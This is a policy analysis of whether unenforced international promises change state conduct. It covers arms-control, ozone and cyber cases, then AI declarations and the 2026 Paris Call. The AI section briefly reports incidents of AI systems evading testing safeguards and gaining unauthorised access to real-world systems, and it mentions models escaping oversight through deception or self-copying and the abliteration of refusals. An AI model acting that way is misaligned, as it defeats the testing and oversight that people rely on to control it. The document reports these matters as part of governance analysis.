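The synthesis is a poor guide to promises about weapons and war. It covered only treaties between more than two countries, which excludes the main Soviet-American arms agreements. It also excluded political declarations such as the Helsinki Final Act. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that it covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. The original plan was to study effects on health and its social causes, which may be one reason so little of the evidence is about military restraint. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that some treaties outside trade and finance may simply lack rigorous study.

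More studies would not entirely solve this problem. Estimating a treaty's effect requires measurable conduct and enough non-members to compare with members. No state is known to have placed a nuclear weapon in orbit since 1967, so members and non-members of the Outer Space Treaty have the same record on its central promise. Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and those that cheat hide it. Most states that existed in 1928 soon joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact, so its defenders have to compare periods of history that also differ in other ways.

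*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2025) is a statistical study of how long states took to join disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States took longer to join if a treaty imposed stronger obligations or if they had a rival. They joined more quickly if a treaty was precise or gave more authority to outside bodies. So the early members of a demanding disarmament treaty are likely to be states with few rivals, whose restraint matters least. Comparing their conduct with that of later joiners would make the treaty look more effective than it is.

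### Experiments with promises

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning who faces which rule. They cannot do this with governments, but they have done it with volunteers and officials.

In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the kind of promises governments make about climate change. Volunteers played a game in which a group had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The players proposed a target and pledged amounts, but the pledges were not binding. In some groups, they could also review what the others had pledged or contributed. Review led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but it did little to raise their contributions. This fits the synthesis, in which oversight and transparency alone made no detectable difference.

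*No False Promises* (2017), by Emilie Hafner-Burton, Brad LeVeck and David Victor, found that people with policymaking experience were less willing to support an international agreement when non-compliance seemed likely. This reluctance could produce the pattern Downs and colleagues described, in which states mostly keep their agreements because officials avoid those they expect states to break. It also suggests that many officials take promises seriously before making them, though the Soviet decision to sign the Biological Weapons Convention shows that not all governments do.

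According to Simmons, Michael Tomz's survey experiments on international law suggest that a legal agreement also raises ordinary citizens' expectations of compliance. But volunteers in a game risk small sums and survey respondents risk nothing, while a government that gives up a weapon may be risking its country's safety. No experiment has reproduced that risk.

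## Whether a declaration grows into a stronger agreement or fades

Most statistical studies measure what states do after they sign or ratify a particular text, but a weak agreement may matter mainly for what governments negotiate next. The UN Charter followed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and the Stockholm document followed the Helsinki Final Act. In 2001, however, negotiators failed to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

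### Stepping stone or substitute

Defenders of weak first agreements argue that governments can often agree on an aim years before they can agree on limits. A declaration, they say, records the aim and gives officials a reason to keep meeting. Because nobody risks a lawsuit, officials can share information more freely and try to persuade one another, and they can later write the results into a treaty. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, found versions of this argument in several schools of research on "soft law", or rules without full legal force.

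Critics think a declaration can take the place of a stronger agreement. Public alarm makes governments willing to accept burdens for a limited time, and signing a declaration may use up that willingness. Ministers can cite the declaration as proof that they are acting, campaigners may turn to other causes, and governments that never wanted limits can insist on waiting to see whether it works.

Shaffer and Pollack add that some states deliberately promote soft rules to weaken binding ones they dislike. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. They expect soft and binding rules to reinforce each other when powerful states broadly agree, and to work against each other when those states disagree about how to divide the benefits and burdens.

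States may also have good reasons to stop at a weak agreement, so a declaration that never becomes a treaty hasn't necessarily failed. Guzman and Meyer point out that binding rules bring heavier sanctions, which deter more violations but harm everyone when a violation happens anyway.

Neither argument is easy to test. A treaty may follow a declaration only because governments had become willing to accept limits, in which case the declaration added nothing. A declaration can crowd out a stronger agreement only if governments would otherwise have agreed to one. Case studies summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2000) also found that non-binding instruments mostly supplemented binding law, so it is easy to attribute a treaty's effects to the declaration that supplemented it.

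### The nuclear testing moratorium

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 fallout from one American test reached a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to the death of a crew member. President Eisenhower worried about his country's image as well as the fallout. He told his advisers that year, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

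In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was halting its tests. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too. All three governments rushed through more tests in September and October, and talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

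The moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Few unenforced promises have changed conduct so visibly, but much of the change was temporary. The superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly all of them in the sixteen months after the pause ended. Averaged over the period from November 1958 to the end of 1962, that is nearly 50 a year, compared with about 38 a year before the pause. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure includes British tests and excludes underground ones, but it suggests that the moratorium postponed tests more than it prevented them.

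The negotiators in Geneva could not agree on inspections. American officials wanted to visit the sites of tremors that might be earthquakes or secret tests. For a time they normally demanded 20 visits a year, while the Soviet Union usually offered three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He and the American president were also under pressure from their own armed forces to resume testing. Khrushchev yielded first and resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin.

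Two years later the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could drop the demand for inspectors because the treaty did not cover underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. The treaty was legally stronger than the moratorium but narrower, and it was also a declaratory agreement.

The pause probably did not lead to this treaty. The United States had suggested a ban limited to these three environments as early as 1959, so the idea came out of the talks during the moratorium. But Khrushchev rejected it until late spring 1963, after testing had resumed and, along with the Cuban missile crisis, had renewed public fear. The talks probably contributed more than the pause, because they showed which kinds of test the two sides could ban without inspectors.

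Critics of weak agreements have a better case against the 1963 treaty than against the moratorium. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but note that it eased worldwide anxiety about fallout and made underground testing routine. Fear of fallout had been the main source of public pressure for a ban, so the treaty probably weakened support for a complete one. The two sides were still deadlocked over inspections in 1963, so the treaty did not displace a complete ban that was ready to sign. But governments did not conclude a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it.

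A later moratorium has lasted much longer. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). In Eisenhower's time, the Pentagon constantly pressed to resume testing. Under the later moratorium, the directors of the weapons laboratories have certified every year that they can keep the arsenal reliable without explosions. The United States no longer needed to test, which probably explains the difference better than the wording of either promise.

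### The ozone convention

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) widely in spray cans and refrigerators. In the 1970s chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. By 1985 some governments had restricted CFCs at home but could not agree on international controls, as the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* explains.

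In March 1985, at a conference convened by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), governments adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, which set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties promised to do research, share information about alternative chemicals and meet regularly. They also promised to control activities if evidence showed that these were damaging the ozone layer or likely to.

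In a separate resolution with no legal force, the same conference asked UNEP to convene a working group on a CFC protocol, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and authorised a treaty conference "if possible in 1987". Until then, states were to control their CFC emissions "to the maximum extent practicable".

The resolution was mildly worded but controversial. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on a history by the American negotiator Richard Benedick, the United States and its allies introduced it at the last moment. European industry opposed it, and many governments were "at best unenthusiastic". It passed with help from Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands, and under pressure from UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba.

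Governments met the target date. The Montreal Protocol opened for signature on 16 September 1987 and took effect in January 1989, according to ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher, 1992) also covers its restrictions on trade with states that stayed out, concessions to developing countries and provision for reviewing the limits. Governments have since revised the protocol eight times, and every UN member has ratified it.

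The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until 1988, a year after the Montreal conference, so its legal obligations can hardly explain the Montreal Protocol. The non-binding resolution contributed more to the Protocol, because it kept the working group going and gave it a target date.

New evidence also helped. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that a large hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica each spring. Researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole when delegates met in Montreal, but its discovery made delay much harder to defend. In 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, announced its support for international limits and said it could develop substitutes if there was a market for them.

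The stepping-stone argument fits this case best. The convention did not reduce the political will for a stronger agreement, because governments had already tried to agree on controls and failed. Without the convention, they might still have reached a protocol after the discovery of the ozone hole, but probably not by 1987. The outcome also fits Shaffer and Pollack's prediction, since the positions of the United States and the European Community had moved close enough for them to reach a deal.

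### The nuclear pledges of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use on the battlefield or at sea. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The pledges were unilateral, with no joint text, inspection or exchange of data, and either side could drop its own without notice.

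Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest nuclear cuts up to that time. The total is uncertain because nobody outside the Soviet government knew how many weapons it had at the start. By the estimates Corin reproduces, the American stockpile of tactical weapons fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. The Soviet, later Russian, stockpile fell from somewhere between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590 over the same period. The high and low Soviet estimates differ by 6,700 weapons, more than the entire American reduction.

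The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* lists the pledges and compares them with what each side has reported.

| Pledge | What the two governments have reported | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| US: destroy ground-launched short-range weapons | Withdrawals complete in 1992, destruction in 2003 | Exact numbers |
| US: take tactical weapons off ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Complete in 1992 | Whether the US will put such weapons back at sea |
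| Russia: eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads | A Russian general said in 2007 that the promise covered all ground-force weapons, but gave no destruction figures | Whether it has kept some |
| Russia: take tactical weapons off surface ships and multipurpose submarines; destroy a third of naval ones | Removal complete; 30% cut on nuclear submarines | Number destroyed |
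| Russia: halve its air-force and air-defence warheads | Cuts of 50% and 60% | Number destroyed |

Even the American figures are hard to reconcile. By one account, the United States had 850 warheads for its Lance missile in 1991, but official records show that it had dismantled 1,170 Lance warheads by 1997.

Sceptics argue that both governments would have made the cuts anyway. The American Joint Staff had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery, because the shells were troublesome and expensive and accurate conventional weapons could do much of the same job. The Russian legislator Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons were due for retirement. Moscow had also moved its tactical weapons out of most of the Soviet republics before Bush spoke.

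But Pentagon officials had strongly opposed the Joint Staff's recommendation, and Bush's announcement went further than either the military chiefs or his national security adviser had proposed. Bush acted after the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 made him fear that Moscow would lose control of its weapons. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow had much the same worry, especially about weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Bush's speech made it easier for Gorbachev to act on that worry, because he could present Soviet cuts as a response to American ones. The pledges probably made the withdrawals faster and larger, although many of the weapons would have been withdrawn within a few years anyway.

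The 1991 US and Soviet pledges to cut tactical nuclear weapons did not lead to a treaty on those weapons. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1997 to discuss the subject, but the talks ended in 2000 without result. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on longer-range weapons copied the 1991 approach. The United States wanted parallel cuts with no formal agreement and signed a treaty only because Russia insisted on one. The treaty was short and had no verification provisions.

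Suspicion grew in the absence of data. In 2020 the State Department said that Russia had not kept its promise to eliminate all its ground-force warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* replied that Russia had kept most of its pledges, and that the new sea-launched nuclear missile Washington was planning would break an American pledge. In 2005 Russia assured other governments that all its tactical weapons were on its own territory. But in 2024 the president of Belarus said that Russia had moved "several dozen" nuclear weapons to his country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*.

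Most of the cuts have nevertheless survived. An American commander said in March 2026 that Russia had up to 2,000 warheads for these shorter-range weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the number at 1,477. Either figure is a small fraction of the 1991 Soviet stockpile. The expense of rebuilding that stockpile may protect the reductions better than the promise does.

### The cyber pledge of 2015

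On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly help others to do so. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

The best-known test of the pledge came from a private company, FireEye. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered 72 hacking groups that the firm believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and recorded 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. The number of break-ins active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers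 thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By the autumn of 2015 the monthly count was already below ten, according to Lawfare, a law and security publication. FireEye therefore treated the agreement as only one point in a longer change and offered three other explanations:

- Xi was bringing military hacking under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state equipment for private gain.
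- FireEye and others had publicly exposed Chinese operations in 2013, including a military unit that had stolen from companies for years.
- The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was openly preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, credited the indictments for the decline. If he was right, the pledge mainly recorded a concession China had already made under American pressure. FireEye saw a further drop in attacks just before Xi's visit, which might have been an effect of the agreement, but China may just have wanted to avoid embarrassment during the trip.

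The count is also an imperfect measure of theft. FireEye saw only part of the world's networks, mostly through its customers and investigations, and more careful hackers could lower the count without stealing less. Thirteen of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan after the pledge. In several cases they went after technology with both military and commercial uses, such as navigation software, so it was unclear whether those intrusions broke the rule. FireEye also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups, some of which may have been contractors or criminals.

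In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment. Since about 2014, according to the indictment, the hackers had been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer networks. One such break-in can give hackers access to many victims while adding little to a count like FireEye's. Some of the apparent relapse may therefore have been theft that outsiders had missed.

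### What separated growth from decay

Ozone is the only one of these four cases where a weak promise led fairly directly to a broad and demanding agreement. Four cases are too few to prove why, but they differ in important ways.

| | Testing moratorium | Ozone convention | 1991 pledges | Cyber pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled meetings | Talks with no deadline | Working group with a target date | None | Regular talks that lapsed after 2017 |
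| New evidence of harm | Little on fallout, but the Cuban crisis renewed fear of war | Antarctic ozone hole | None after the Soviet break-up | None comparable |
| Substitute | Underground tests | Other chemicals | Accurate conventional weapons | None as cheap |
| Outside observers | Good for atmospheric tests, poor for underground ones | Scientists in many countries | Very few | Private firms with a partial view |

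A schedule helps most when it includes a date for a decision. The Geneva test ban talks had gone on for years without one when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Vienna resolution gave governments two years to produce a protocol, so those that wanted controls could treat further delay as a failure. But a deadline would not have settled the dispute over inspections at Geneva, and the Montreal negotiations might also have failed if the United States and the European Community had remained far apart.

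Evidence of harm does most to strengthen an agreement when it points to an activity that governments could restrict next. The ozone hole, for example, strengthened the argument for limits on CFCs. In 1991, by contrast, the main danger was that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons. Once Russia had collected them on its own territory, that danger seemed to have passed, and governments seemed to have much less reason to negotiate further.

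A substitute makes a promise easier to keep, but it can also determine how much more states will agree to later. The superpowers gave up atmospheric tests because they could test underground, which left them less reason to stop testing altogether. Substitutes for CFCs removed much of the reason to make CFCs, so producers had less to lose as governments tightened the limits. No substitute for stealing designs was as quick or cheap, so the temptation to resume stealing remained strong.

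Outside observers matter partly because they help governments that keep their word get credit for it. Scientists could measure CFCs in the air regardless of what governments reported. Russia may have carried out nearly all its 1991 pledges, but it released so little information that other governments could not tell, and it got little credit. FireEye gave China some credit in its reports in 2016, although the firm could not see enough to confirm that the theft had stopped.

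Unenforced promises also depend heavily on whether leaders stay committed. Khrushchev abandoned the moratorium under military pressure. Kennedy won over his military chiefs in 1963 by promising them continued underground testing and better monitoring, and the Senate then approved the treaty. The 1991 pledges outlived Gorbachev's presidency and the Soviet Union because Yeltsin had the same reasons to collect the weapons. Obama left office sixteen months after the cyber pledge, and by 2018 his successor was in a trade war with China, so Beijing had less American goodwill to lose by stealing again.

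## AI declarations since 2023 and what signatories have done

Since 2023, governments have signed several declarations on artificial intelligence (AI). None of those in the table below is a treaty, and none provides for inspections or penalties. They are too recent for the kind of statistical study that political scientists made of the IMF's rule on currency restrictions. The evidence is mostly the texts, the lists of signatories and what the signatories did next.

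| Instrument | Main promise | Who joined | Notable absentees | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summits: The Hague (February 2023), Seoul (September 2024), A Coruña (February 2026) | Principles for responsible military use of AI | About 60 governments at each of the first two; fewer than half of those attending the third | China in 2024; the US and China in 2026 | A new text at each summit |
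| US-led declaration on military AI (2023) | Ten measures, including a responsible human chain of command | 47 states by November 2023, 54 by March 2024 | China, Russia | One meeting in March 2024, with plans for three working groups |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Cooperate to identify and understand the risks of the most capable models | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Russia | Further summits; a scientific report |
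| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Link national safety institutes; develop proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' text | China | A network of institutes; the Paris summit did not take up the thresholds |
| Biden-Xi statement, Lima (November 2024) | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The US and China | Other nuclear-armed states | Talks lapsed when the US presidency changed hands |
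| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI | 60 signatories, including China | The US, the UK | New Delhi summit |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Wider access to the benefits of AI, through voluntary cooperation | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Another summit planned for 2027 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | A request for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new international institution | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | The US, China, the UK, France | Open for endorsement; the Paris Call refers to it |
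| Paris Call (November 2026) | Common evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | Nine governments and nine companies | The US, China, Germany; Google and Meta | Britain wants to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027 |

### Which governments signed what

The United States and China have signed the same multilateral AI text only when it required little of them. Both joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in this short text. The signatories' only dated commitment was to meet again in 2024, which they did.

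The texts adopted in Seoul were more specific, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers named dangers such as models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. China signed neither text. Brazil had signed at Bletchley but was not on the ministers' list.

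Governments missed this deadline, although they had met a similar one, set in 1985, for a protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the Paris meeting was supposed to build on the promises from Seoul but "ignored them entirely". France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its focus to include innovation and investment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that participants presented security threats and company safety plans in hotels around the city because the official programme had no room for them. The ozone negotiators had a working group, but the ministers in Seoul made nobody in particular responsible for the work, so the next host could drop it.

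The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, apparently for different reasons (Torchio 2025, *The Paris Summit*). A British spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address national security (quoted by thezvi, *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*). The new Trump administration had rescinded earlier American safety initiatives in January because it saw them as obstacles to innovation, according to Euronews (2025). A government may therefore refuse to sign because it thinks a text is too weak or because it has lost interest in the subject.

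Major-power support for the summit texts on military AI has shrunk. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's text in 2023, but China did not endorse the second, and neither country endorsed the third. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that 47 states had endorsed the separate American declaration by November 2023. That declaration is mildly worded. States "should take appropriate measures" to develop and use military AI responsibly, according to the text reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. In March 2024, the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned working groups under five chairs, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military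 Use of AI* (2024). That is more follow-up than most AI declarations have had, but it falls far short of changing a weapons programme.

Safety returned to the agenda in September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They pointed to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. These incidents may have worked somewhat like the Antarctic ozone hole, by showing a specific harm that governments could ask companies to prevent. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the call at its launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026).

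The wording is stronger than in the earlier declarations. The leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which revives the idea dropped in Paris. But these are requests, and the leaders did not promise to do anything by a particular date. Most of the companies whose models would have to be tested are based in the United States or China, which did not sign.

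France was not among the first signatories either, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted. It hosted its own meeting seven weeks later.

China has promoted agreements that emphasise access to AI more than its dangers. In July 2026, it and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, according to Lingua Sinica. No major Western economy joined. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which did join, also signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call two months later.

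### The wording of the Paris Call

The Élysée published President Emmanuel Macron's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and the official list of nine governments and nine companies. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Press counts differ, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and adding the Japanese company Sakana AI.

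In the September Call, leaders told companies that testing should be mandatory and that evaluators should have "sufficient access". The text that some of those companies signed in Paris in November is much weaker on independent testing. In it, developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets no outsiders test its models could argue that it is keeping this promise because refusing access is its existing practice.

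| Promise | Made by | Qualifier | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers, developers | No date | They could see whether it exists, but it can never be late |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All signatories | Only "non-sensitive" findings | Partly, because they can't see what a signatory withholds |
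| Comply strictly with rigorous safety standards | All signatories | Standards that national authorities have set or recognised | Only in countries that have such standards |
| Disclose what models can do, their limitations and known risks | Developers | None | Partly for public models, hardly at all for internal ones |
| Support independent evaluation | Developers | "Where appropriate", then "as appropriate" | Hardly, because each company decides what is appropriate |
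| Install mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | Operations "within their control" | Only if a company demonstrates them |
| Share information about serious incidents | All signatories | They "recognize the value" of doing so | No, because the text does not require anyone to report a given incident |
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Concerns must rest on "reasonable grounds" | Yes |

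The shutdown promise is one of the firmest, and it covers training and internal use, where outsiders see least. But the text does not specify when a company should shut a model down. A company that installed a working switch and never used it, whatever its model did, would have complied. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the words "within their control" exclude such a model once other people have copies. Users can alter these models to stop them refusing dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration, and the developers merely "acknowledge" this risk.

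The section on incidents begins with a firm commitment to reporting and early warning. A few lines later, the commitment weakens to a recognition that it would be valuable to strengthen existing arrangements and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Diplomats often use such wording when they agree on a subject but not on what to do about it.

Whistleblower channels may matter more than they seem to, because any citizen can find out whether a government has set one up, and employees can report breaches that no outsider would notice. Soviet germ weapons scientists did so after defecting. In the Paris text, governments promise channels that staff can use "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". Keeping that promise may require new laws in some countries.

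Unlike the Helsinki Final Act, the Paris Call sets no date for a review, but some follow-up has begun. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Three days after the meeting, Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI security, international governance, computing power and defence.

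#### Does it lack teeth?

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the Paris Call for lacking enforcement. The signatories also did not agree on shared limits to risk. Macron had summed up the outcome as a commitment by everyone to assess the most advanced models independently and publicly. That overstates the promise, which the text qualifies twice with the word "appropriate".

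CeSIA had already argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that states and companies would abandon, circumvent or ignore voluntary principles. The title mocks the seven "chakras" used as themes in New Delhi. CeSIA wants common red lines and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance with them.

CeSIA is right about the text, but most treaties also lack penalties. The absence of limits is more unusual and seems more serious. If the signatories had agreed, for example, that no company should release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, governments and journalists could check each release against that rule. As it stands, they can mostly just compare a company's conduct with the company's own view of what is appropriate.

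The list of signatories is also a problem because it does not include the United States, China, Google or Meta. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments recorded this in separate accounts of the meeting and did not sign a joint text, although *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes it as a signed agreement. In June 2026, the Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

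The promise probably required little change from either government. Neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear strike, or to have changed its nuclear command system because of the statement. The Geneva talks lapsed when Donald Trump succeeded Biden. The Asia Society blames this mainly on the choice of officials, who were diplomats and White House staff without the technical knowledge to examine AI models or the authority to regulate them.

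Trump and Xi revived the idea at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the meeting, but the United States had published no such statement as of the Asia Society's briefing in June. By July, both countries had agreed to the dialogue, according to Sheehan (2026) in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The United States also announced it after another summit in September, along with a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

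The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

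If Xi did agree to what Bessent described, the promise is much broader than the one made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because an officer who approves a list of targets chosen by a computer is "involved" in the decision even if he spends ten seconds on each. Nobody has explained whether the promise covers weapons that have to react faster than a person can, such as automatic missile defences.

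The Shenzhen agreement has no text, which matters more because the promise itself is unclear. Stimson and the Soviet dissidents had texts to quote, but the only account of this agreement comes from an American minister, so nobody can quote its terms to Beijing. Either government could later say that it had agreed to something narrower, or to nothing.

Sheehan doubts that the two countries can now make binding agreements "with real teeth". He would rather have each make its own systems safer and tell the other how it tests for dangers. Neither would have to take the other at its word, he argues, because in a detailed technical conversation officials can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. The Asia Society expects even this exchange to take at least one to two years, because in both countries the people who understand the models are not the people with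 authority. Such an exchange could reduce the suspicion that drives each side to hurry, though it would not by itself limit what either side builds.

### Safety institutes and testing

The British government announced the first AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and ministers listed it among the summit's results in a statement to the UK Parliament. But the declaration probably did not produce the institute, which grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that Britain had set up earlier in 2023. The government's interest in the subject explains both the summit and the institute, which is another example of the selection problem.

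The network between institutes is more plausibly an effect of the declarations, because no government could have created it alone. In Seoul, leaders declared a shared ambition to build such a network. It still exists under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Paris signatories want it to help make test results comparable. China, which signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, set up a counterpart to the institutes in 2025, as Werbach notes.

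At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, and some of them kept that promise, but late. Nearly six months after the summit, three of the four had not yet given the British institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By the end of 2024, however, the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*.

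Britain had no legal power to demand early access to American models, so without the Bletchley pledge it would probably have struggled to test them, at least so soon.

In the United States, testing seems to depend much less on declarations. The Trump administration abandoned its predecessor's safety agenda and renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet by June 2026 the centre had testing arrangements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Asia Society. An executive order that month encouraged developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to assess what the models could do in cyberattacks. Government nuclear laboratories had been testing Anthropic's models in secret since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological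 weapon. Since the administration rejects the declarations but continues testing, it is presumably doing so for national security, and would probably have done so without the Bletchley summit.

There have been reversals too:

- Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit of 2025. Tech Policy Press sees this as a change of label to match the work the institute was already doing.
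- The American centre narrowed its work to cybersecurity and alignment, meaning whether systems act as their creators intend, as part of a wider retreat that Werbach describes.
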